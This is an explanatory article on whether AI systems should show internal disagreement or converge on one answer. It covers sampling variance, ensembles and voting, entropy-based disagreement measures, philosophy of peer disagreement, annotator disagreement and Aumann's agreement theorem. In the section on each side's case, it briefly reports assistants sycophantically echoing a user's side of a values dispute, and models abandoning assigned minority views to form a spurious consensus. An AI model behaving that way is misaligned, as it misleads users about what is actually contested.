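# Should AI systems express internal disagreement or converge on a single view?

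## What it means for an AI system to disagree with itself

Internal disagreement in an AI system means that the system produces conflicting answers or probabilities, although people treat it as a single source. Examples include a chatbot that answers "true" and then "false" to the same question, and a diagnostic service that consults four models and receives four different diagnoses. The people who build such a system have to decide whether it should settle on one answer and present only that, or keep the alternatives open and show some of them to the people who use or oversee it. This choice affects the system's accuracy and whether anyone notices its errors.

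Users often cannot see when an AI system disagrees with itself. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 719 hypotheses from published business research. In mid-2025 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5 mini, whether each hypothesis was true or false, using the identical prompt ten times, and compared the replies with the published findings. The model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. On the remaining 13%, about 95 hypotheses, the replies conflicted, and Cicek told SciTechDaily that several split five to five. Someone who asks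 about one of these hypotheses only once sees a single answer and no sign that asking again might reverse it.

The same article put ChatGPT's consistency at about 73%, but that is the share of hypotheses the model got right every time. It gave the same answer every time on 86.8% of hypotheses, including roughly 100 that it always got wrong. Repeating the question reveals the hypotheses on which the model's answers vary, but doesn't distinguish those it always gets wrong from those it always gets right.

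### Where the conflict can sit

Disagreement is easiest to find in repeated samples, since anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it the same question twice. It can also appear in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three diagnoses with a probability for each. In one example, an underweight patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. In its reasoning, the model compares tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis and assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ordinary training for reasoning rewards one correct answer per question. Puri and colleagues argue that it often suppresses such alternatives, so that the model repeats its leading answer even when others are plausible.

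Conflict can also occur in a model's internal activity, the numbers a neural network computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word. The network might represent two candidate answers but output only one. Detecting this requires access to the network itself and care in interpreting the results.

Finally, disagreement can arise within a panel, which is several models, or several copies of one model, answering the same question. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, had five leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rate claims from the company's users on a five-step scale from True to False. The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims. Many of these gaps were a single step, such as True against Mostly True, but on 23% of the claims the furthest verdicts were at least two steps apart, and on 3% one model answered True and another False. The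 models nevertheless rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76% of their answers. The study had no list of correct verdicts, so it measured disagreement, not error. Users of a product built on only one of these models would not have seen the disagreement.

### Holding, exchanging, reporting and acting

Arguments about whether an AI system should converge often confuse four different acts: holding several hypotheses, exchanging opinions, reporting and acting. Holding several hypotheses means giving each some probability, which philosophers call a credence, as the model did with its 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the patient with the bloody cough. Exchanging opinions begins when a second model sees the first one's answer or reasons and may revise its own. Reporting is telling the doctor the result, which might be the word "tuberculosis" or the whole list with its probabilities. Acting is what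 someone then does, such as isolating the patient. That can be sensible even though the model's figures make tuberculosis more likely absent than present, because a missed infection can do far more harm than an unneeded stay in a side room.

Each of these acts can fail while the others succeed. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) examines the step from holding different views to exchanging them, in discussions where models on a panel see one another's answers and revise their own. It describes two ways a panel can reach a wrong consensus. Members that disagree may stay silent, so the others never see the objection, or they may state it to members that keep their earlier answers anyway. Instructions to speak up help with the first problem but not the second.

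AI systems can have trouble reporting their internal disagreement. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What is the main city of France?" A model can answer "Paris", with or without adding "75%" or that it is very sure, but the reader learns what the alternatives are only if the model also says that Toulouse or Marseille are possible. Kirchhof and colleagues found that even reasoning models did badly when asked to describe their own spread of answers in this way. Drawing many samples first and then summarizing them worked, so the information was in the system even though a direct request did not get it out.

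*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) describes an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. A conventional system reports viral myocarditis at 78%. Four models with different training data instead propose viral myocarditis, pericarditis, an anxiety disorder and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease that calls for a genetic test. A doctor who saw only the first report would have no particular reason to order that test, though the example is hypothetical and doesn't show how real patients would fare.

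### Votes, ensembles and calibration

The most common way to turn many answers into one is a majority vote, which groups the answers and returns the most frequent one. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the answers are samples from one model. An ensemble combines its members' answers by a fixed rule, without any discussion. The rule can be a vote, or it can average the members' probabilities, which is a form of opinion pooling.

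Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem gives voting good theoretical support. It implies that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not on a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is wrong more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over independent samples converges on whatever answer the model gives most often, correct or not. More voting therefore removes the randomness of sampling but not the model's bias. If a model gives the wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a vote over 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

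Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a majority vote discards a correct answer. They drew 16 answers from each of three reasoning models for each of 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, while a correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%. When the majority was wrong, a minority answer was right 43% of the time, and in the other 57% none of the 16 answers was correct.

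Identifying the correct minority answers is harder than knowing that they exist. Ma and Zhang also generated eight further answers by another method and replaced the voted answer when enough of the eight agreed on a different one. When the model produced the eight answers by writing programs that a computer ran, requiring six to agree corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. When a less accurate model produced them, the same threshold introduced more errors than it corrected.

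Whether a stated probability deserves trust depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make the same point with a text predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each word.

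### How disagreement differs from uncertainty

A panel of models can be unsure without disagreeing. Suppose ten models each give a probability that a claim is true. In one panel, all ten answer 0.5. In another, five answer 0.9 and five answer 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both, so a system that reports only the average hides the difference between them.

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, makes the difference exact. For a yes-or-no question with probability p it is

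H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the answer is certain. With several members there are two ways to use it. One can average the probabilities and then take the entropy, which gives the panel's total uncertainty. Or one can take each member's entropy and then average, which gives the uncertainty that the members have individually. The first is never smaller than the second, and the gap between them is the part that comes from disagreement:

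disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

For the first panel that is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for the second 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Panel | Average | Total uncertainty | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answer 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five answer 0.9, five answer 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Ten answer 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

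The formula is standard in machine learning. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists its uses, including choosing what data to label next and deciding when a model should decline to answer. A single set of probabilities cannot supply the disagreement term because, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes, the two entropies are equal when there is only one member, so the gap between them is always zero.

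The two panels call for different responses. When all ten answer 0.5, polling them again is pointless. If the claim concerns something like a coin toss, the user should plan for both outcomes, but if all ten lack the same fact, the user has to look for it outside the panel. When the panel splits between 0.9 and 0.1, at least half of it is badly wrong about the chances, so it is useful to compare the two sides' reasons and find evidence that would decide between them. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the uncertainty from this kind of disagreement as reducible in principle, since more data narrows the range of models that fit. If the answers differ because the question has several readings, however, the remedy is to ask the user what the question means. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of ambiguity separately.

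In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a task that involves reading a list backwards. It wrote three programs that looked different but shared the same mistake. Their entropy is zero when they are grouped by what they do when run, which looks like certainty. A second model, GLM4-9B, made a different mistake on the same task, so the disagreement between the models revealed a problem even though neither had solved the task. Among easy problems on which at least three of six programs were wrong, five or more of Qwen3-8B's six programs shared one wrong behavior 49% of the time. With three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

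That success depended on the two models failing differently. In the third row of the table, ten models agree on 0.9, so disagreement is zero, but all ten may be making the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call such shared errors the invisible part of the models' uncertainty, because comparing the models with each other can't detect them. So although high disagreement is good evidence of a problem, low disagreement is much weaker evidence that there is none.

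### The case on each side

One argument for converging is that users usually need to act, and often can do only one thing. A majority vote among several answers tends to be more accurate than a single sampled answer, while asking for a list of alternatives can make the first answer worse. When Puri and colleagues trained a model to give three diagnoses per case, the average number of correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. On programming tasks, however, the first answer became more accurate. Visible dissent can also mislead. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent from the rest about 61% of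 the time. A user who treats every such split as a warning will distrust a panel whose majority is almost always right. Abtahi, who wants medical systems to preserve disagreement, acknowledges that too much information could overload doctors. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), he proposed showing them the consensus with an indicator of uncertainty, and the minority diagnoses only on request.

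The argument for keeping and showing disagreement is that a verdict alone leaves out information. In another of the calculations by Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right with probability 0.938. If a user learns that the vote was eight to six, that probability drops to 0.845, so she should trust the verdict less. On contested questions of value, there may be no correct answer. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that in such cases the pattern of disagreement should help determine whether a system decides, inquires further or passes the matter to a human. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) says an assistant should not hide a dispute over values by echoing the user's side of it. Consensus may also be spurious. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that models assigned to represent minority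 perspectives in policy discussions adopted the majority's position, and the result looked just like real agreement.

The cases for convergence and for expressing disagreement are largely compatible. The first is strongest when applied to how a system acts, and the second when applied to which views it holds and reports. A system could keep three hypotheses, report two and act on one. Conflicts arise when one of these steps interferes with another, as when discussion eliminates a correct minority answer or a longer report leads its reader to a worse decision.

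Several kinds of evidence bear on those conflicts. Philosophers ask whether two equally well-informed people who disagree should each move towards the other's view, and Robert Aumann's agreement theorem gives conditions under which rational agents cannot knowingly disagree. This work rests on assumptions that language models may not satisfy. Researchers can estimate how much a second opinion adds by counting the mistakes that different models share. Experiments on panels can test whether discussion raises accuracy, but they mostly use questions with known answers, so they offer little evidence about disputes over values. Studies of model internals may uncover hypotheses that never reach the output, but researchers must then show that these hypotheses influence what the model does. In judged debate, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge, which tests whether open conflict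 helps an overseer who knows less than the debaters. Only studies of users can settle whether people make better decisions when they see the disagreement.

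## Philosophers on disagreement between equals

Two people can study the same evidence with equal skill and still reach opposite conclusions. Philosophers call them epistemic peers if each is as well informed as the other and as likely to be right about the question. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers have argued about what peers should do when they discover they disagree. Conciliationists think each peer should move her confidence towards the other's. Their opponents defend steadfastness, the view that a person may at least sometimes keep her original opinion. The debate is mostly about what to believe after exchanging opinions, and it bears only indirectly on what to report or do.

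### The restaurant bill and equal weight

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. One works out the shares in her head and is confident that everyone owes $43, while another is just as confident that everyone owes $45. The two have done this many times and have usually agreed. When they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that each should become less sure of her own figure and more sure of her friend's, until she considers the two about equally likely.

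He thinks the same holds when no simple sum can settle the matter. Two weather forecasters with the same data, training and track record put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Before they began, both would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to have made the mistake. They also knew that each would then find her own reasoning convincing, so the fact that she does is no new evidence that she is right.

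In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) calls the general position the equal weight view and defends it with an argument about bootstrapping, which means gaining confidence in one's own reliability without any outside check. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and initially consider themselves equally good at it, but one of them is justified in being 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. She would then have strong evidence that she is the better judge, without having learned the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd, even if she really is the better judge, because comparing verdicts gives her no evidence of it.

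The view doesn't always require splitting the difference. In Elga's refined version, a person's confidence that she is right should match the confidence she would have had before thinking the question through:

P(I am right, after the disagreement) = P(I would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances).

Suppose a person knows that her friend thinks badly in hot weather, and expects in advance that the friend will be the mistaken one in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements. When they disagree in hot weather, she should be 80% confident that the friend is mistaken. The rule therefore covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself as well as peers.

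Richard Feldman reached a similar conclusion while treating belief as all-or-nothing. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* quotes him as saying that neither side's point of view is privileged and that both should suspend judgment. Kelly points out that treating belief this way leaves some disagreements without a compromise. An atheist and an agnostic can't meet halfway if the only options are belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. But if they hold credences of 0.1 and 0.5 that God exists, they can both move to 0.3.

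### Judging a peer without the disputed reasoning

The diner who got $43 might argue that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43. Christensen rules this out with a principle that philosophers call independence, under which a person judging who made the mistake must not rely on her own reasoning about the disputed question. The diner may consider their track records, how tired they are and how much wine they drank, but not her own calculation.

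Some cases seem to refute the principle. If the friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner can surely dismiss the answer. Christensen replies that she can do so because of how she reasoned. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. High confidence alone would not justify dismissing the answer. Suppose a man adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery and finds that it has lost. His friend then adds them up and says that it has won. The man may have started out 99.9999% sure that the ticket would lose, but he should now be much less sure, because either of them could have added wrong.

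Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, considers a harder case. Rory has just read a magazine article about the Black Death, and her colleague Max, normally her equal in general historical knowledge, tells her that the Black Death never happened. She clearly shouldn't become unsure, but independence appears to bar her from using her evidence about the plague. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, maintains that independence, properly understood, doesn't have such results. As Justin describes Christensen's reply, Rory can suspect that Max is joking or drugged, which is more likely than an honest mistake.

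Justin prefers to narrow the principle so that Rory must set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Rory can't appeal to common historical knowledge, because she and Max are peers in it, but she can appeal to the article. This fix is fragile. Justin concedes that if Max had read the same article, Rory might again have nothing to cite, and that what counts as common historical knowledge is unclear.

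Independence also affects how much conciliation threatens people's convictions. Thoughtful people disagree about almost every political and moral question, so the equal weight view might seem to require suspending judgment on all of them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. In his answer, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and have also disagreed about whether humans have souls and what role rights play in ethics. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still believes that Beth was wrong about those related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion. This answer lets people keep strong convictions, but Elga acknowledges that the people they count as peers on controversial questions will tend to be those who already share their views.

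### Whether conciliation discards evidence

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that it ignores the evidence the peers started with. Suppose two people with the same evidence give a hypothesis credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that both may need to move, but not by the same amount, because only one misread the evidence. After they meet, their evidence includes the original material and both credences, but splitting the difference uses only the credences.

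Kelly also describes two peers who make similar mistakes. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. If the equal weight view is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both, even though they have only averaged two overconfident credences. He proposes instead the total evidence view, on which the reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and the peers' judgments about it.

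This is a serious objection to splitting the difference as a complete account of rational belief. It helps less during a disagreement, because whoever misread the evidence usually believes she read it correctly. Justin sees a more general problem, since disagreement is one kind of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. Another kind is a warning to a pilot that she may be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. Philosophers still dispute whether such a warning should change what she believes about her fuel supply. Justin argues that if such evidence should change beliefs, conciliation between peers probably follows, and that if it shouldn't, the problem extends well beyond peer disagreement.

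### Whether evidence permits more than one attitude

Conciliation also seems to depend on uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a claim rational. Permissivists deny this. If they are right, one person could rationally hold a credence of 0.7 and another a slightly lower one on the same evidence, and Kelly asks why either should have to change theirs. He believes uniqueness is false, although he doesn't rest his main objection on that.

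Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who have the same patient and the same records. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. One doctor is 65% confident in the simpler theory, while the other gives it only 35%. The simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while admitting that his colleague's 35% is just as well supported as his own 65%. He should either move towards her figure or conclude that she has weighed the evidence badly.

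Justin needs only the weaker assumption that at most one credence is the most accurate response to the evidence. Two people may both be rational without both being as accurate as possible. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) likewise argue that a peer's dissent can reveal inaccuracy even when nobody has reasoned badly. This defense works for questions about rain and restaurant bills, but it is harder to apply to disputes over values, where it may be unclear what an accurate answer would be.

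### Conciliation about conciliation

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism itself, so a conciliationist seems bound to lose confidence in her own theory. Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, explains why Elga came to see this as more than an embarrassment. Suppose *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends following only the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody could follow all of *Consumer Reports*' advice. A method for forming beliefs has the same defect if it recommends one belief and also recommends switching to a rival method that forbids that belief. Elga proposed exempting the method from its own advice, so that people conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement.

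Gausselin argues that a similar problem remains. Tom is 90% confident that Jimmy is his peer, so he moves towards Jimmy's view on some question. Jimmy then says he is only 10% confident that he is Tom's peer. If Tom splits the difference, he ends up at 50% and no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, which removes his reason for moving. Exempting conciliationism from its own advice doesn't help, because Tom and Jimmy disagree about whether Jimmy is a peer, not about conciliationism.

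Justin answers the original objection in terms of credences. If most peers favor conciliationism and only a few firmly reject it, a weighted average of their credences could still be fairly high. But Gausselin cites Christensen's 2009 estimate that opinion was divided about evenly, and an even split would leave little confidence in the view. Christensen told the interview magazine 3:16 AM that disagreement had made him significantly less confident in conciliationism, though he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the theory allows.

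### Believing a theory and working on it

Another objection comes from the history of science. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of combustion despite strong evidence against it, and many naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Cocchiaro and Trpin report that philosophers of science often see value in such stubbornness, because a community that converges too early may abandon a theory that further work would have vindicated. Computer simulations of scientific communities, covered in a later section, support this concern.

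Cocchiaro and Trpin's main example is the dispute in early 2020 between the epidemiologists Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson. They disagreed about how deadly COVID-19 was and whether severe restrictions would greatly reduce deaths in the long run. The two had comparable credentials and roughly the same data, so conciliationism would have required each to move toward the other's view. Yet their persistence may have encouraged different lines of research. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists face pressure both to conciliate and to stand firm. Conciliation is usually the better response when little new evidence will arrive, as when two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. The case for standing firm is stronger when inquiry will continue, as when two teams investigate rival explanations of a rare disease. They add that scientists whose findings guide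 policy must also consider the harm a mistaken position can do.

Much of this conflict disappears if one separates what a scientist believes from what she defends or investigates. Suppose two teams have rival explanations of the disease, and after talking, both give each explanation a credence of 0.5. They have conciliated completely, but it still makes sense for each team to test a different explanation. A researcher can even argue for a theory she considers less likely than its rival, as long as she doesn't misstate her confidence. Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, calls this kind of commitment endorsement and distinguishes it from belief.

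A practical worry about this distinction is that people may not work hard on theories they doubt. But they can have motives other than conviction. Cocchiaro and Trpin mention work by the philosopher Michael Strevens suggesting that scientists who seek credit, rather than truth, spread themselves across more research programs. With AI, it is easier to separate working on a theory from believing it. A developer can instruct one copy of a model to build the best case for each hypothesis, and use a separate procedure to set the credences.

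### Whether copies of a model are peers

Cocchiaro and Trpin note that philosophers who find the strict definition of a peer unrealistic complain that only "epistemic clones" could satisfy it. Two copies of a language model come close, since they have the same training and abilities and, given the same prompt, the same evidence. When ChatGPT answers "true" five times and "false" five times to an identical question, as it did for some of the business hypotheses that Cicek and colleagues tested, nothing about one reply makes it more trustworthy than another. The case for lowering confidence is at least as strong here as in the restaurant case.

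Kelly would resist part of this conclusion. He observes that someone who notices that two of her beliefs conflict needn't abandon both, because her evidence may support one much better than the other. Justin, responding to a later version of that comparison, thinks peer disagreement is more like one person reaching opposite conclusions about the same question on two occasions, from comparable evidence. He thinks it would be unreasonable for that person to throw out the second answer just because it contradicts the first. Sampling an AI system repeatedly fits Justin's description closely. Kelly's point still applies when the system can return to the evidence. If two samples disagree about what a program does, running the program is better than giving both answers equal weight.

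Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence of being right. Justin gives figures for two copy editors who check the same texts. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the remaining 10%, when each is right half the time. Each editor is therefore right 85% of the time overall, but 50% of the time when they disagree and about 89% (80/90) when they agree. If the second editor were a perfect duplicate of the first and repeated every mistake, the two would always agree, and their agreement would leave the figure at 85%.

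Copies of a language model fall between these extremes, because their agreement is evidence against random errors but not against the model's consistent ones. Like Kelly's two overconfident peers, copies that share a bias can settle on 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.3, and each will seem to confirm the other. People face a milder version of this problem. During the COVID-19 dispute, Ferguson said most epidemiologists agreed with him, but Cocchiaro and Trpin suspect he was thinking of those he knew, who may have shared his background and so not have reached their opinions independently.

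Models from different companies are not clones, and they may be peers on some subjects but not others. Based on Elga's rule, developers can test this by collecting questions with known answers on which two models disagree and counting how often each model is right. If one is right in 80% of such disagreements about medicine, a system that gives both answers equal weight ignores useful information. The test needs questions similar to those the system will be asked, and it assumes that both models have seen the same material. If only one has read the patient's records, it makes sense to show them to the other first. A later section covers the separate empirical question of how much different models share mistakes.

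### Disagreement among the people who build AI

Disagreement also arises among the people whose judgments shape an AI system. Developers often train models on labels from annotators, such as judgments of whether an online post is hate speech. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term perspectival homogenization for any aspect of a system's development that excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its influence. A majority vote discards the minority's labels, while averaging numerical ratings only weakens the minority's influence. Developers can also exclude a perspective through their choice of annotators.

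Suppose two of five annotators recognize a slur that the other three have never encountered. A majority vote labels the post harmless, the model learns that label, and the dataset doesn't record the dispute. Fazelpour and Fleisher link such practices to systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic or failed to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech. Elga's version of equal weight doesn't support the vote either. The two annotators know something relevant that the others don't, so the five are not peers on this question.

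Fazelpour and Fleisher give four reasons for valuing disagreement that concern knowledge rather than fairness. One is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and methods to a task, so they are less likely to make the same errors. They also tend to exchange information more thoroughly, because they don't assume others already know what they know. Another reason comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that people who have collectively examined and resisted a form of oppression often understand it better than others do. Belonging to the affected group isn't enough for this understanding, so hiring more annotators from that group may not supply the missing knowledge.

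Argument itself is also useful. People who expect a challenge look for evidence and scrutinize the other side's case, and groups that argue do better on some logic puzzles than groups that don't. Finally, disagreement is higher-order evidence. If annotators were split over a certain type of post, users should have less confidence in how a model trained on their labels handles such posts. Conciliationists make the same argument, and here it is a reason to keep a record of the dispute.

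The framework divides each development task into three stages:

- **Antecedent stage:** Developers decide whether disagreement could improve the task and whose perspectives to include. Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the common assumption that it matters only for subjective questions, since medical experts also disagree about how to label clinical data. They suggest finding people with relevant knowledge through community and advocacy groups.
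- **Process stage:** Developers decide how participants will work and communicate. An evaluator might notice that an AI system's output could expose private information when someone combines it with another dataset. If everyone works alone and a majority vote follows, her warning looks like an outlier. Asking for reasons along with labels lets others assess it, and developers can limit the friction by choosing who sees whose dissent.
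- **Outcomes stage:** Developers decide what to record and tell users. They can keep each annotator's label and reasons, along with information about how they chose the annotators.

Fazelpour and Fleisher want to protect only relevant disagreement, which they expect to help most in tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that depend on particular experience. For routine tasks, differences in background may add little. An annotator's reasons can also show that she has no evidence or has made a logical mistake, in which case her label should count for less. But developers must often judge relevance before they know the right answer, and they may share the majority's blind spots. The framework is also a philosophical argument about human participants, so its claims about social diversity give no direct reason to expect the same benefits from several copies of one model.

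Fazelpour and Fleisher also favor giving competing views balanced space in an AI system's answers when those views are equally well justified. When there is a justified consensus, they suggest presenting views roughly in proportion to their support, because equal space would make outlying views seem better supported than they are.

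## Theorems on when rational agents must agree

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents can't disagree about the probability of a claim if they start with the same probabilities (a common prior), revise them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting probability for the claim. This holds even if the agents have seen completely different evidence and have no idea what the others have seen. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall that as students they couldn't believe the paper, and neither could their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow.

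### The theorem and its proof

The theorem describes the world as a finite list of possible states, exactly one of which is true. An agent's evidence divides the list into cells. She learns which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell it is. Her probability for an event A is then

P(A given her cell) = P(A and her cell) / P(her cell),

where P is the common prior.

For two agents' probabilities to be common knowledge, both agents must know them, both must know that both know them, and so on without end. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures this as an ant that starts at the true state. The ant can walk to any state in the same cell, and it can switch between the two agents' divisions any number of times. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every state the ant can reach. Suppose Bob's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6}, and Carly's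 are {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} and {6}. An ant that starts at 1 can get to 3 through Bob's cell, then to 4 through Carly's, then to 5 through Bob's, but it can never get to 6.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let R be the set of states the ant can reach. The ant can always cross a whole cell, so R consists of complete cells of Bob's, and equally of complete cells of Carly's.
2. Suppose it is common knowledge that Bob's probability for A is q. Then he would arrive at q in every one of his cells inside R, so P(A and cell) = q × P(cell) for each of them.
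3. Adding these equations together gives P(A and R) = q × P(R), so q = P(A and R) / P(R).
4. The same sum over Carly's cells shows that her probability is also P(A and R) / P(R). The two probabilities are therefore equal.

Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to make Bob and Carly agree. In another of Liang's examples there are four equally likely states, and the event is {1,4}. Bob's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, and Carly's are {1,2,3} and {4}. If the true state is 2, Bob's probability is 1/2 and Carly's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But Carly can't rule out state 3, where Bob wouldn't know whether her probability was 1/3 or 1. So she doesn't know that he knows her probability, and they can go on disagreeing.

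### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

Agents rarely start out with common knowledge of each other's opinions. In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that they can get it by talking. If two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible states keep announcing their current probabilities and revising them after hearing the other's, they always end in agreement, even if they never mention their evidence.

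Liang works through a case with nine equally likely states. Bob's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, while Carly's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The event is {3,4}, and the true state is 1.

| Round | Bob | Carly | What the announcements reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Nothing new. Bob's figure shows that he is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and Carly's shows that she is in {1,2,3,4}, but each already knew that about the other. |
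| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Bob isn't in {4,5,6}. If he were, Carly's 1/2 would have told him that the state was 4, and he would have moved to 1. |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nothing more. |

Carly changes her mind only because Bob repeated himself. She now knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, which is all they could have learned by comparing their cells directly.

Rational agents can look irrational on the way to agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational agents can repeat the same two conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In another of their examples, the agents exchange the figure 1/4 four times, seeming to agree, before both jump to 3/4. They proved that any finite sequence of probabilities could come from two rational agents, unless one claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. We therefore can't conclude that either of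 two AI models reasoned badly from the probabilities they exchanged on their own. It also isn't always safe to stop a discussion once the numbers match, since the agents in the second example would have stopped at 1/4.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and that Alice, having heard this, replies that it is 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, because hers already takes his 5% into account. He might say 85% or 95%, but she can't predict whether his figure will be above or below hers. Most people would instead expect him to rise to 10% or 15%, as if the two were haggling. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) concludes that rational disagreements should look like random walks that end in agreement,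 and remarks that hardly any real ones do.

Two agents who already agree may even have reason to change their estimates. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review on the forum LessWrong of the 1982 paper, describes a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favors heads. When they compare figures, both should become about 94% sure, because they may have seen different flips. If they knew they had seen different flips, they should be about 99% sure, and if they knew they had seen the same one, they should stay at 90%. Averaging their figures would leave them at 90%. How much their agreement should raise their confidence depends on how much their evidence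 overlaps, which they can't tell from the two figures alone.

### How much conversation agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, each as short as two bits. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that expression equals 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Before proving this, Aaronson had suspected that reaching agreement might take an impractically long conversation, which would have explained why honest, rational people disagree.

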